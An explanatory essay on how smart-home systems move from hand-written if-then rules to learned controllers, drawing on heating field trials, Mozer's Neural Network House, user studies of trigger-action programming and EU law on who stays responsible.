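# Machine learning in systems of connected products, and the rules that keep people responsible for them

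## Connected products, rules and learned behaviour

A connected product is a physical product with sensors, software and a network link. Many can also act on their surroundings. For example, a thermostat starts the heating, a lock turns its bolt, and a charger charges a car battery. Several such products and the online services that support them form a system of connected products once the actions of one affect the others. The controller is the part of the system that turns measurements into action.

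Designers and residents used to write the controller's instructions by hand, and often still do. Increasingly, though, a company fits the controller to data, so nobody has written down the conditions for starting the heating or closing the blinds. Van Beek, Giaccardi and colleagues write in *The everyday enactment of interfaces* that more than 530 million homes will probably have at least one type of automated system by 2027. They describe life in such homes as full of conflicts between what residents find appropriate and what the technology does.

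The EU's Data Act defines a connected product by how it handles data, regardless of whether it can act on its surroundings. *Connected product*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, gives the Act's wording. An item counts if it collects data about its use or environment and can communicate that data, unless its main function is to store, process or transmit data for somebody other than its user. A wireless bathroom scale therefore counts, although it cannot change anything in the room, while a hosting company's server does not.

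### One signal through one house

The example home is an ordinary house with four connected products: an electric heat pump, motorised blinds, a door lock and a car charger. Its heating is based on a real system that Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues ran for a month in an occupied house in Indiana (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, 2025). In the example home, the heating controller runs on an online service.

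At four on a winter morning, a sensor in the duct that carries air from the rooms back to the heat pump measures 18 °C. The thermostat sends this reading and the heating's electric power use to the online service, which fetches a forecast of outdoor temperature and sunshine. The controller uses this data to plan the heating for each of the next 24 hours, but carries out only the first hour of the plan. It sends a temperature setting back to the thermostat, and the heat pump starts. At five, the controller discards the remaining 23 hours of the plan and makes a new one from a fresh reading.

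The other three products are relevant to that decision. Open blinds let in sunlight, which reduces the heat the heat pump needs to supply. The car charger uses the same electricity supply, so running it and the heat pump together creates a high peak in demand. The door lock's record is weak evidence of whether anyone is home.

### The same decision, written and learned

Suppose the resident wants 18 °C from midnight until six and 20 °C for the rest of the day, which was the schedule in the Indiana house. When should the heating start?

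A hand-written rule is an instruction from a designer or user, typically of the form "if this happens, do that". Home Assistant's *Understanding automations*, part of the manual for a home-automation program, describes such a rule as having a trigger, an optional condition and an action. For heating, the trigger might be the clock reaching six, the condition that somebody is at home, and the action a setting of 20 °C. The house is then still cold at six, because the heating has only just come on. The resident can move the trigger to five, which will be too early in March and too late in January, or add a condition about the outdoor temperature, and then one about wind. Designers turn to learning partly because these exceptions accumulate.

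A person can inspect nearly everything about the hand-written rule. They can read its text before it runs and a record of each run, called a trace, afterwards. Home Assistant's *Testing automations* explains that the trace shows which trigger started the run, whether each condition passed, what each action did and which variables changed. A resident who wakes up cold can open the six o'clock run and find, for example, that the condition "somebody is at home" failed because a phone had dropped off the network. Home Assistant keeps only the last five runs of each rule unless someone changes the setting, so the records cover five days for a daily rule and five hours for an hourly one. Google's *Execution logs* describes a similar record for rules on the company's platform, covering the starting event, the condition checks and the actions.

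Learned behaviour is action that comes from a model fitted to data, so that no person wrote the condition for it. The Indiana controller had the resident's schedule as a target, and no line anywhere about when to begin warming the house. What it had was a small physical model of how the indoor temperature $T$ changes:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{1}{C}\left(A_{eff}\,I_{sol} + \eta\,P_{BH} + COP\cdot P_{HP} - \frac{T - T_{out}}{R_{out}} - \frac{T - T_m}{R_m}\right)$$

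Here $C$ is the heat it takes to warm the house by one degree. The first term in the brackets is heat from sunshine, $I_{sol}$, with $A_{eff}$ acting as the window area. The next two are the heat from an electric backup heater with efficiency $\eta$, and from the heat pump, which delivers several units of heat per unit of electricity (the factor $COP$). The last two are the heat that the indoor air loses to the outdoors (at temperature $T_{out}$) and to the building's mass (at $T_m$), each slowed by a resistance. When the mass is warmer than the air, heat flows back into the room. Software estimated $C$, the two resistances, $T_m$, $\eta$ and $A_{eff}$ from the house's records.

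Three more fitted numbers are weights. Every hour the software searches for the plan that minimises the weighted sum of the squared difference from the wanted temperature, the squared power of the heat pump and the squared power of the backup heater. Because power is squared, one hour at 4 kW adds 16 units before weighting, while two hours at 2 kW add 8, so the plan tends to spread the warm-up over the hours before six. Whether heating starts at four or five depends on the nine numbers and the forecast.

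An engineer can read all nine numbers. The software also solves each planning problem exactly, so anyone who has the numbers, the sensor reading and the forecast can repeat the calculation and change one input at a time to see what moves the start. But the software adjusts the numbers every midnight, so an engineer can explain a cold morning on Tuesday only if someone saved Tuesday's numbers. Giaccardi and Redström (2020), in *Technology and More-Than-Human Design*, see this as part of a general break with industrial design, because development and use now run together, whereas design used to come before production.

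The nine numbers also depend on the resident's habits. If the resident usually leaves the blinds open, the fitted $A_{eff}$ will reflect that. A new hand-written rule that closes the blinds at noon would then make the model overestimate the incoming sunlight until enough midnight adjustments had gone by. The trace of the blinds rule would not reveal the problem, because the rule itself would be working correctly.

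The resident sees much less than the engineer does, only a setting on the wall, rounded to half a degree because the thermostat accepts nothing finer. This is still a favourable case, because Mulayim and colleagues gave their model a physical structure partly so that people could interpret it. The software they started from fitted general matrices with no direct physical meaning, and a deep neural network is even harder to interpret.

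Over its month the learned controller used 20.9 per cent less heat-pump energy than a constant setting, after correcting for weather, though the confidence interval is wide (2.6 to 38.3 per cent). It also kept the house cooler, and there were three reports of discomfort. The researchers had priced discomfort at $3 per degree per hour, the local cost of 20 kWh of electricity, but that price affected the plans only indirectly, through the midnight changes to the weights. Using home heating as their case, Kuijer and Giaccardi (2018) argue in *Co-performance* that a device can embody an idea of appropriate heating while people keep the judgement of what is appropriate. That fits what happened in Indiana, where none of the nine numbers represented "too cold" and the occupants had to report it.

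The difference between written and learned behaviour also matters legally. The EU's AI Act excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", a phrase the European Commission interprets in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The six o'clock rule is plainly outside the Act. The Indiana controller is harder to place. The Commission excludes software that uses machine learning only to estimate parameters for an established physical model, which fairly describes six of the nine numbers. But it counts reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its strategy in response to a reward, as an AI technique, and the three weights change that way. They probably bring the controller inside the definition, since they alter how it chooses and not merely how fast it computes. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court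 of Justice can settle the point.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of it

Whether a person wrote the condition is a separate question from whether a person must agree before the system acts. A person is in the loop if the system needs their decision before it acts, on the loop if they only watch and can step in, and out of the loop if they do neither.

Google's help page *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes a feature that builds a heating schedule from the resident's own adjustments. With Suggestions, the resident accepts or rejects each proposed change. With Automatic, the software changes the schedule and sends a notification. Off stops the changes. In the Commission's terms, a recommendation that software applies automatically is a decision, so switching from Suggestions to Automatic moves the resident from in the loop to on the loop. A resident who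 has stopped reading the notifications is in practice out of the loop, even though the setting is still Automatic.

Whether a person is in the loop also depends on the decision. A resident who approves a new Tuesday schedule is in the loop for the schedule, but not for each start of the heat pump under it. A hand-written rule also turns up the heat at six without anyone approving it at the time, but its author chose that condition beforehand, while the owner of a learned controller did not choose the conditions it acts on.

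An override is when a person cancels or replaces a system's decision, such as by turning up the dial at five in the morning. On a learning thermostat, an override can also change future settings, because the software treats adjustments as evidence of what the resident wants. Turning the heat up once for a feverish child may start to change next week's schedule. The resident can permanently erase everything the thermostat has learned, but can't erase only part of it.

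### Three things people call rules

People use the word "rule" for three different things in a house like this, so a demand that the system "have rules" could mean any of them.

A learned model replaces rules that produce behaviour, such as "At six, set the heating to 20 °C".

Other rules limit behaviour. A fixed limit is a bound that a person writes and that is enforced outside the learned part, which cannot change it. In Indiana the planning step kept the power of the heat pump and the backup heater between set minimums and maximums, whatever the fitted numbers were. In the example home the resident might add that the temperature must never fall below 16 °C. Fixed limits do not make the learned part easier to understand, so even with a power cap there is no written reason why the heat pump starts at four.

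Other rules bind people. Since 12 September 2025, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) explains, the Data Act has given users of connected products rights to obtain their data and move them elsewhere. The Act also requires businesses to design such products so that users can access the data, but only for products placed on the market after 12 September 2026. The Act does not itself change how a heat pump runs, and it works only if people at the company comply or an authority makes them. The resident receives data, which may fall well short of explaining the four o'clock start. A household's own rules also bind people, for instance that only the adults may change who can open the front door.

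A rule set is a group of rules that together define what a system may do and what the people around it may and must do. It can include all three sorts of rule.

### The question in design research

Interaction designers were asking who is in charge of such products before most of the current law existed. In *Products as Agents*, Cila, Smit and colleagues (2017) thought their field was wasting the technology on products such as clothespins that announce dry laundry and socks that count their washes. They proposed treating connected products as agents, meaning only that the products' actions affect people and one another, and set out a scale with three levels. A Collector, such as a fitness band, gathers data and feeds it back. An Actor, such as the Nest thermostat, also responds to the data. A Creator would also change its own form or use. Creators were still mostly a prospect, though they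 cited a robot that built a model of its own body and used it to work out new behaviour.

They also sorted the existing products by their connections. Some report their status to a user and accept commands, like the lock in the example home. Some learn from their users, like a learning thermostat. Some exchange status with other products to control rule-based behaviour, as the blinds might. Others have no connection but adapt internally.

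The scale is limited here because it measures how much a product does, not how it came to do it, so blinds that follow a hand-written rule and a heat pump that runs on a learned model are both Actors. The paper is more useful on conflicts between products. It borrows a scene in which household appliances have conflicting needs for the same blinds. Closed blinds keep the coffee machine's milk fresh and the room cool, while open blinds give the plants light. Residents settle such conflicts for now, but Cila and colleagues expected products to negotiate more of them. They wanted designers to leave room for an override, because no product can foresee every situation. For example, a talking sports shoe that teases its wearer for standing still is funny among friends but embarrassing at a bus stop, and the shoe cannot detect the difference. Many of their examples are prototypes or art projects,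 so the paper is better as a source of vocabulary than as evidence of how people fare with these products at home.

Smit then discussed products that anticipate. The lecture, summarised in Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Who's in Charge?* (2019), included a short film about a smart spoon and a smart tissue box. The spoon registers a lot of ice cream and the box a lot of tissues, so the system infers heartbreak and the radio plays sad songs, but the owner had only dropped ice cream on a shirt. Smit worried that as predictions improve, decisions will shift to the network and the user will become more passive.

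A year later, in a short workshop paper on human-robot interaction, *Predictive relations as part of designerly HRI*, Smit (2020) distinguished adaptive systems from predictive ones. An adaptive system follows a profile, drawing on what the user is doing now, stored patterns of the user's past behaviour, and expert knowledge. A predictive system adds forecasts, of the weather for example, and data from similar profiles at a different stage of the life cycle. Smit says that a predictive system acts on a "ruleset", meaning instructions that produce behaviour, which is a narrower sense of the term than the one used above.

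By this division, the Nest schedule is adaptive, since Google says it draws on the resident's adjustments, the thermostat's motion sensor and the phone's location. The Indiana controller is predictive because it uses a weather forecast, although it learned from only one house. A controller that is fully predictive in Smit's sense might also use records from similar houses with older heat pumps, and start heating earlier because those pumps weakened in their fifth winter.

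Smit's evidence was limited to an argument and a short exercise in which 30 design students added predictions to an existing smart device. Smit leaves open whether such products will lock people into rigid routines or make them more resourceful, and concedes that designers do not yet know how to steer between the two. But the distinction changes what people can inspect. The owner of the spoon could at least identify the shirt as the reason. If the heating starts at four because of what happened in other people's houses, the resident will find no record of the reason at home.

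## Why designers turn to machine learning

The usual argument for replacing hand-written rules with a learned model starts from how quickly device states and possible rule conflicts multiply. Twenty devices that can each be on or off have $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, joint states. Forty rules make $40 \times 39 / 2 = 780$ pairs, any of which could conflict, and adding one more rule creates 40 more pairs.

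Designers don't write a rule for each joint state, so the number of states, though correctly calculated, doesn't show that rules are hard to write. The rule "When the last person leaves, lock the door" covers every state of the other nineteen devices, because the designer decided that those states shouldn't affect the lock. Rules become hard to write when many conditions should affect what a device does, and few conditions should affect a lock.

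The number of joint states is a problem for machine learning too. A home that entered a new joint state every minute and never repeated one would take 728 days to visit them all, so a model fitted to its records has to extrapolate in almost every state. In *Machine Learning for Designers*, an introduction for people who design interfaces, Hebron (2016) writes that recovering every rule from a set of outcomes is as hard as foreseeing every outcome of a set of rules, so the examples must include rare cases as well as common ones.

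A million states is a lot for a person to check, but a program can step through them in seconds and flag each one in which the door is unlocked and nobody is home. The number of states is therefore at least as good a reason to check rules by machine as to give them up. Pairs of rules are a bigger problem, because two rules can conflict without naming the same device.

### Two sensible rules and a wasted afternoon

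Suppose the resident of the example home writes a rule in July that closes the blinds if the room rises above 23 °C. In October the resident adds another that starts the heat pump if the room falls below 20 °C. Both rules are reasonable, and neither mentions the device the other controls.

On a clear day in February, it is 5 °C outside. The house loses 0.2 kW for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and the open blinds let in 5 kW of sunshine. At 23 °C the house loses only 3.6 kW, so the room is still warming when it passes the limit at eleven in the morning and the blinds close. They cut the sunshine to 1 kW, and the room begins to cool. If it takes 2 kWh to change the temperature of the house by one degree, the room reaches 20 °C a little over two and a half hours later, and the heat pump starts. It has to supply 2 kW of heat to hold the room at 20 °C, while the blinds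 keep out 4 kW of free heat.

The trace of each rule would show that it ran correctly. The obvious fix is a third rule that opens the blinds when the room falls below 21 °C. That works at one in the afternoon, but it also opens the blinds on a winter evening when the room cools after sunset. The rule therefore needs a daylight condition, and the resident has three rules to remember instead of two.

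*Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a checker for conflicts of this kind. It describes each rule by the device that triggers it, the device that acts, and the properties of the room that the acting device changes, such as temperature, humidity or light. It then compares rules in pairs and reports a chain if one rule's action changes a property that triggers another rule, as with the blinds and the heat pump, or interference if two different devices change the same property. These conflicts can create security risks as well as waste energy. In one of the paper's examples, a heater comes on below 20 °C and a window opens above 25 °C, so an attacker who controls only the heater can get the window open.

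They tested the checker on official apps for SmartThings, a home-automation platform. They started with 185 apps and excluded those that bundled many rules or involved only web services, leaving 60. The checker found 99 possible interactions among these, 60 of them chains. Sixty rules make 1,770 pairs, so at most about one pair in 18 interacted. At that rate, the home with forty rules would have about 44 interactions to check instead of 780 pairs.

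Even 44 is probably too many, because the test for interference ignores direction and would count a heat pump and a backup heater that warm the same room together. Huang and colleagues also concede that their checker does not rank interactions by severity, and that interactions depend on the house, since a window may affect the temperature in one home and barely affect it in another. They describe an earlier system, IoTSafe, that handles these differences by testing the devices in the actual home to find which ones affect each other.

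That dependence on the house is a better reason to use machine learning than the million states. A controller that planned the blinds and the heat pump together would leave the blinds open in February, because closing them would raise the cost of its plan. This planning needs no machine learning, but it does need the numbers in the example (0.2 kW per degree, 5 kW of sunshine, 2 kWh per degree), which differ from house to house. Few residents could supply them, and surveying every house would be expensive. Software can estimate them from the house's records, as it did in Indiana.

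### How people fare with if-then rules

Designers would have less reason to turn to machine learning if people wrote rules easily and well. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) cites encouraging results from Ur and colleagues, who asked people what they wanted from a smart home and found that if-then rules could express every wish that required programming. When asked to build rules, people got about 80 per cent right.

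Huang and Cakmak suspected that these results hid a confusion between events and states. An event happens at a moment, like a doorbell ringing, while a state lasts, like rain. Actions differ in the same way. Sending an email is over once the email has gone, but a lamp that a rule has switched on stays on until something switches it off.

Researchers first asked 60 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs, when given rules would act. For rules triggered by an event, 75.8 per cent of the answers were that the action would happen at the moment of the event. For rules triggered by a state, only 36.7 per cent were that it would happen at the moment the state began, and many people expected it at any time while the state lasted. Only about 7 per cent of people realised that a rule requiring the clock to turn ten and the doorbell to ring would never run in practice.

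Then 42 other people built rules in an interface modelled on IFTTT, a popular online service for such rules. One task was to send yourself an email on days when you get to work by nine. Half of them wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am". Both parts are events, so someone who arrives at ten to nine gets no email. Twelve people wrote a version that works. Another task was to keep the heating off unless it was below 40 °F outside. Thirty-three people wrote the rule that turns the heating on, but only six of them also wrote one to turn it off again. The July rule for the blinds has the same fault, since nothing reopens them.

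None of the 42 had used IFTTT before, and practice might remove some of these mistakes. Changing the wording may not help much. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a study of 85 non-programmers, found that people like "when" for events, but that it may not help them tell an event from a state any better than "if" does. The design of the interface may matter more. *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, by Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, compared eight commercial interfaces against nine classes of error that people make when writing rules.

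People also find it hard to predict what a faulty rule will do. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury and colleagues (2019) sorted faults into ten classes, to do with control flow, timing and mistaken expectations. They showed 153 people rules that someone else had written, half of them faulty, and asked what each rule would do. Most classes of fault made the behaviour harder to predict. This weakens the common argument that anyone can inspect hand-written rules, because residents can read a rule in full and still misjudge what it will do, and they are most likely to misjudge the rules that need attention.

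In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), thirty participants spent 84 hours in a simulated 3-D house with 162 devices. Each saw a set of rules malfunction, looked for the cause and changed the rules. Ten of them had only the usual list of rules to help them. In four of the five tasks, no more than two of these ten fully fixed the problem. In the other task, which required changing one time setting, five did.

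In one task, blinds opened when it was dark outside. Some participants added a rule to close them at ten in the evening, believing this would stop the first rule from opening them later, but each rule runs on its own. Only one of the ten fixed the problem, by adding a condition to the original rule. In 21 of the 50 unaided sessions, participants showed some confusion about what the "if", "while" and "then" parts of a rule mean, and all 21 ended in failure. Programming experience helped a little, but sometimes got in the way. Because they were set on using a loop, which these rules don't have, seven people gave up on fixing a garage door that stayed open. Six of them had programmed before.

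Zhang and colleagues tested something close to letting the product work out the rules for itself, with mixed results. They built two tools that proposed repairs using a logic solver, not a model fitted to data. In one, users marked on a timeline what should or should not have happened. People with this tool did significantly better than the unaided group in three of the five tasks, but they took about eleven minutes per task instead of five.

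The other tool inferred the mistakes from the user's own corrections, such as closing a blind just after a rule had opened it, which is much the same evidence a learning thermostat uses. The tool brought a significant improvement in only one task. In the task where an entrance gate sometimes stayed open all night, it did not produce a correct repair in any of its ten sessions, because people do not make corrections while they are asleep. A product that learns from overrides has the same weakness, whether a solver or a neural network does the inferring. It will do best with errors that people notice and undo right away, such as a room that is too cold at breakfast.

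The studies give good reason to distrust rules that residents write alone. They don't show that learned behaviour would serve those residents better, since none of them compared the two, and the most successful remedy kept the rules and helped people repair them. The participants were residents or stand-ins for residents, and a company's engineers, who test their rules before selling a product, may make fewer of these mistakes.

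### Things that people can show but not state

Hebron advises designers to use machine learning only if no viable conventional approach exists. Training and running a model costs more than writing ordinary code, and the result is less predictable. Learned models are often right about complicated things, but conventional software is more reliable for mundane tasks like sums, which it practically always gets right.

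Hebron illustrates what counts as viable with face recognition. People do it instantly, but nobody can write down the conditions for a match, because a face's proportions and colours change with every angle and every light. Examples are easy to collect, so face recognition suits machine learning. Hebron generalises from this to problems that examples can capture but a formal description cannot.

Many ordinary household requests are hard to translate into sensor readings, as Chan, Gharat and colleagues (2026) show in *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House*. One example is "remind me to take the food out of the microwave if I forget". No sensor measures forgetting, so the system has to detect that the microwave door opened, that the power consumption rose and fell, and that the door then stayed shut for a certain time. A designer can write a rule for that sequence by hand, but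 the rule is long and works only in homes with those sensors. "After dinner" is harder because no single sensor reading identifies dinner, so Chan and colleagues use software that recognises activities from patterns in the readings.

In their solution, the trigger is a short program that combines the output of activity recognition with the time and the sensor readings. A language model writes the program, but a person with some programming knowledge could read it. In their first study, 40 people wrote 233 reminders, of which the system handled 45.5 per cent correctly. After revisions, the share rose to 76.7 per cent in a test with ten new people. Designers often do need learned recognition, but this is not a reason to use a learned controller, because they can use learning to recognise that dinner has ended and still write by hand what happens next.

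A hand-written rule can also become unworkable as it grows. A heating rule, for example, may gather so many exceptions that nobody dares to change one for fear of upsetting the rest. By then it has lost most of its advantage in readability, and fitting a few weights to records may be the simpler design. Starting with a rule is still useful because it lets a company sell a working product before it has any data, produces records that show which conditions matter, and provides a baseline for the model. If the model can't outperform a simple rule, there is little reason to give up a written condition.

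### What companies gain

Some reasons for choosing machine learning have more to do with the business than with the house. A company that sells a learning thermostat needs readings from people's homes to make the product work, and the readings may be valuable in themselves. In a chapter of Acharya, Alfrink and colleagues' *The State of Responsible Technology 2025* (2025), Kurze, Bischof and Berger write that data on how people use products becomes a commodity for manufacturers, which they see as one reason customers often have so little insight into what a device collects. A thermostat with a fixed schedule can send out its readings too, but learning gives the company a reason for collecting them that customers are likely to accept.

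The ability to update a product after sale is a reason to connect it, but little reason to control it with machine learning. Once a thermostat is online, the company can conveniently refit one model for thousands of homes, but it could also send out a revised hand-written rule over the same connection.

Machine learning also gives companies a selling point. Google calls its product the Nest Learning Thermostat, and a buyer may well take "learning" as a sign of quality. Whether learning saves energy depends on the comparison. The Indiana researchers measured their saving against a constant setting. A hand-written schedule that lowers the temperature at night would also have saved something by that measure, so the figure does not isolate what learning added. A fair claim for a learning product would compare it with the best simple schedule at the same level of comfort.

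Designers probably also turn to machine learning out of habit, though this is harder to document. Hebron expects programmers to rely on designers to discover engaging applications for machine learning. This approach starts with the technique and then looks for a use, which is in tension with the advice to use machine learning only as a last resort. Smit's exercise, in which students added predictions to a smart device, also started with the technique. It is a good way to teach a new material, but it doesn't require students to ask whether the device was better without the predictions.

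### The case for simpler products

The argument from complexity depends on a home having twenty devices and forty rules, and many households may have no use for such a setup. In *Programmable Smart Home Toolkits Should Better Address Households' Social Needs* (2021), Salovaara, Bellucci and colleagues had families try programmable kits and evaluated their experience after six weeks. Even with extensive help, the families found it difficult to identify anything they needed to automate, except for social needs, which emerged in every family. For a household like that, the problem a learned controller would solve arises only after somebody has bought the devices.

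Some of Kurze, Bischof and Berger's evidence counts against the idea that homes need simpler products, though they do not argue for that idea themselves. They gave 27 households a kit of simple sensors, which measured things such as light, humidity, temperature and movement, and a tablet that displayed the readings. One participant's partner claimed to have been in the garden the whole time, but the participant knew from a motion detector at the front door that nobody had gone through it until half past five. The partner, who had been asleep on the couch, asked, "Have you been watching me?" Simple parts do not guarantee a considerate product, since the kit involved no machine learning model, cloud service or outside company and one member of the household could still use it to check up on another.

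They recommend designing with the people affected and collecting little data, and one of the results is very simple. Blind and visually impaired pupils helped to develop the Whether Bird, a plush bird with a wireless link to a rain gauge on the windowsill. When a pupil plucks its beak, it sings one melody if it has rained in the past few hours and another if it hasn't, and only the users know which is which. Weather apps gave the pupils forecasts, but they wanted to know whether the way to school was still wet. A single condition was enough because the designers had found out exactly what the pupils wanted to know. The pupils had rejected voice assistants because they thought using them would make them look needy, and better speech recognition would not have changed that.

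Another objection, from Heuves, a designer writing in the same collection, is that automation stops people from doing things themselves. People who made espresso by hand had to learn to grind, tamp and froth, and some came to value the process, while a fully automatic machine reduces it to pressing a button. Heuves relies on a reading of history and doesn't measure what people lost, and many of them surely cared only about the coffee. Few people would miss operating a heat pump. The objection is stronger for tasks that someone in the house enjoys, and designers can only find out which those are by asking.

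The bird, kit and coffee machine examples all concern single products. They don't help with the February afternoon, when two devices that the resident wants work against each other. That problem needs very little machine learning. In the example home, learning is most useful for the heat pump, because the best starting time depends on properties of the house that nobody can state, and a bad guess only leaves the house chilly for an hour. The blinds can join the same plan or stay on a hand-written rule with a condition for the season. The car charger mainly needs the owner's departure time, which the owner can enter. A model that infers the time from past departures saves a few taps but will be wrong on the day of an early flight.

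The door lock has the weakest case for machine learning, because residents can list who may come in and when, and a mistake could let in a stranger or leave a child outside. If they want the lock to recognize faces, it will need machine learning for that, but they can still write the list of allowed people themselves.

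## How a system of products learns what to do

A system that learns to run a house repeats five steps. It takes readings from sensors, estimates the situation behind them, predicts what will happen next, chooses an action, and adjusts its parameters based on the result. A house from the 1990s is still a good example of the whole cycle, because its designer priced energy and discomfort in dollars and published the prices.

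*The Neural Network House* (Mozer, 1998) describes a converted three-room school near Boulder, Colorado, where Mozer lived. Mozer wanted a home that would program itself, since most people don't want to program a video recorder, let alone a furnace. The software was to control the lighting, heating, hot water and ventilation.

### Five steps in one house

Each room had sensors for temperature, light, sound, motion and the position of doors and windows. The software also received the outdoor temperature, the amount of sunshine, the prices of gas and electricity, and the time. It could operate 22 banks of lights, six ceiling fans, two electric heaters, the water heater and the gas furnace.

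The readings don't always show whether anyone is in a room, because a person reading in an armchair does not set off a motion detector. Mozer dealt with this by a hand-written rule that counts a room as occupied until something moves in a neighbouring room that was empty before. This keeps the light on for the reader, but the rule would presumably mistake a cat walking into the hall for the reader leaving. The controllers for lighting, heating, hot water and ventilation all used this kind of estimate, so one wrong guess could affect several devices at once.

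*The Neurothermostat*, by Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, describes heating software that estimated whether the resident would be home over the next two hours. A table recorded the regular part of the week. A neural network, a model with many adjustable weights, corrected the table using recent history, such as how much of the past hour the house had been occupied and whether it had been occupied at the same time on the same weekday over the past four weeks. Although people often told the researchers that their lives were too irregular for this, the table and network together had about a quarter less squared error, even on the most irregular artificial schedules, than the simple assumption that the house would stay occupied or empty, as it was.

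Every ten minutes, the software chose an action by comparing all 4,096 ways of switching the furnace on or off over the next twelve ten-minute steps. It calculated the expected cost of each sequence and carried out only the first step of the one with the lowest expected cost, much as the Indiana controller carried out only the first hour of its plan. It had to look ahead because the house was slow to warm. By the paper's figures, heating it from 18 °C to 22.5 °C when it was freezing outside took just under an hour.

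Mozer split this choice between two parts of the software. One set the target, such as 21 °C by six o'clock, and the other worked out which devices to use to reach it. The first part learned about the residents and the second about the building, so if the residents' tastes changed, only the first had to learn again.

### The price of a cold arrival

A system could keep the house comfortable by heating it all day, or save energy by turning everything off, but to balance the two it has to measure both in a common unit. Mozer used money, and called the exchange rate a "misery-to-dollars conversion factor".

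Mozer and colleagues worked out the rate from lost work. Suppose someone tries to work for 24 hours in a home 5 °C colder than they would like, and loses $\rho$ hours of productive time. At a wage of 28 dollars an hour, the day's misery costs $28\rho$ dollars. For a period of $h$ hours at temperature $T$, when the resident wants $T^*$, the cost in dollars is

$$m = 28\rho \cdot \frac{h}{24} \cdot \frac{\max(0,\ |T^* - T| - 1)^2}{25}$$

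The formula assigns no cost to the first degree of difference from the preferred temperature, or to a cold house when nobody is home. An hour at 18 °C for someone who wants 22.5 °C costs 57 cents if $\rho$ is one hour and about 1.70 dollars if it is three. Running the furnace for an hour cost 71 cents.

A single decision shows what such prices do. It is four in the afternoon, the house is empty, and the controller must either warm it now or leave it cold. Let $p$ be the probability that someone comes home at five. If the controller heats and nobody comes, the household pays $E$ for wasted energy. If it does not heat and somebody comes, the cost of the cold arrival is $D$. The other two outcomes add nothing, because nobody minds an empty cold house, and the household would have paid to heat an occupied one anyway. The expected cost of heating is therefore $(1-p)E$, and the expected cost of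 waiting is $pD$. Heating is cheaper when

$$(1-p)E < pD, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{E}{E+D}$$

With $E = 0.60$ and $D = 2.40$ dollars, the threshold is $0.60/3.00 = 0.20$, so the heating starts if the chance that someone is coming is more than one in five. If $D$ rises to 5.40 dollars, the threshold falls to $0.60/6.00 = 0.10$.

On a hundred afternoons when the chance of an arrival is 15 per cent, heating every time warms an empty house 85 times and wastes 51 dollars. Waiting every time leads to 15 cold arrivals, which cost 36 dollars at the lower price and 81 at the higher one. The forecast is the same, but the cheaper choice changes from waiting to heating when the higher price is used. Sensor data cannot show which price is right, but better prediction would help by moving more forecasts close to 0 or 1, where both thresholds lead to the same decision.

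Whoever sets $D$ makes a value judgement about how much other people's comfort is worth. The residents never see that judgement, only whether the house is warm or cold when they get in.

Lost wages are an odd basis for that judgement, because the formula, taken literally, makes the cold matter twice as much to someone who earns twice as much, and not at all to a pensioner or a child. Mozer also tried adjusting the factor over several months according to what the residents were willing to pay for gas and electricity. This gives them some influence, but it would probably put a low price on discomfort in a household that is short of money. Mozer had to live with the results himself, whereas employees of a company that sells thermostats choose the price for their customers.

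The price also affects which controller looks best. Mozer and colleagues simulated four ways of heating the house, using eight months of records of when its only resident was home. The costs below are in dollars per day and include both gas and misery.

| Way of heating | One hour of work lost | Three hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 6.77 | 7.05 |
| Constant 22.5 °C | 7.85 | 7.85 |
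| 18 °C whenever the house is empty | 7.49 | 8.66 |
| Timed schedule based on usual working hours | 8.12 | 9.74 |

The learned controller had the lowest combined total for heating and discomfort, whether discomfort was given a low or a high weight. Among the simple methods, turning the heating down in an empty house did better than keeping a constant temperature when discomfort had the low weight, and worse when it had the high one. The simulation favored the learned controller, because the simulated house followed exactly the thermal equations that the controller used, and the simulated resident felt the cold exactly as the formula assumed. The researchers also warned against reading the totals as heating bills, since switching off the furnace is enough to lower a bill.

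### Overrides and silence as data

The lighting is an example of the fifth step, in which the software adjusts its estimates. The first time someone entered a room, the software left the light off. If the person switched it on, the software raised its estimate of the penalty for darkness. On the next visit it chose the dimmest setting, and it chose a brighter one each time the person turned the light up. It learned how bright to set the light in three or four visits.

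This is reinforcement learning, with penalties for electricity use and overrides. Mozer rejected the simpler method of copying the residents' settings because it would ignore the cost of energy.

Once the software had found an acceptable brightness, it occasionally tested the resident with a dimmer one. If the resident did not complain, its estimated cost fell, and in time the dimmer setting became the preferred one. A common form of the adjustment is

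$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + a\,(\text{observed cost} - \text{old estimate})$$

where $a$ is a fraction that sets how fast the software learns. Suppose the usual brightness costs 4 cents of electricity. A dimmer one uses 3 cents, but its estimate stands at 8 because somebody once turned it up. With $a$ at one half, an evening on which nobody touches the switch lowers the estimate to 5.5 cents. A second silent evening brings it to 4.25 and a third to about 3.6. The dimmer light is now the normal one, and the resident has not decided anything.

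This calculation treats a resident's silence as consent. The resident may have been content, but may also have had both hands full, given up correcting the light, or not noticed the error. The software records 3 cents in every case. An override is better evidence because it takes effort and is rarely accidental. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reports a trial in an occupied house in Indiana that avoided the problem by surveying the residents. The controller cut daily heating energy by 19 per cent on average between January and March 2023, and the surveys showed satisfactory comfort. Surveys are practical in a trial, but few people would want to fill one in for their thermostat every winter.

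Lights suit reinforcement learning because the response comes within seconds and a bad guess does little harm. The effect of a heating decision may take hours to appear, and the weather may have changed by then. Mozer therefore chose heating actions by searching through the predictions of a thermal model, and used direct trial and error only for the lights, because residents' preferences are hard to model. The Indiana controller with nine fitted numbers was a compromise, since rewards changed only its three weights. Engineers have also used reinforcement learning to run cooling plants within fixed limits.

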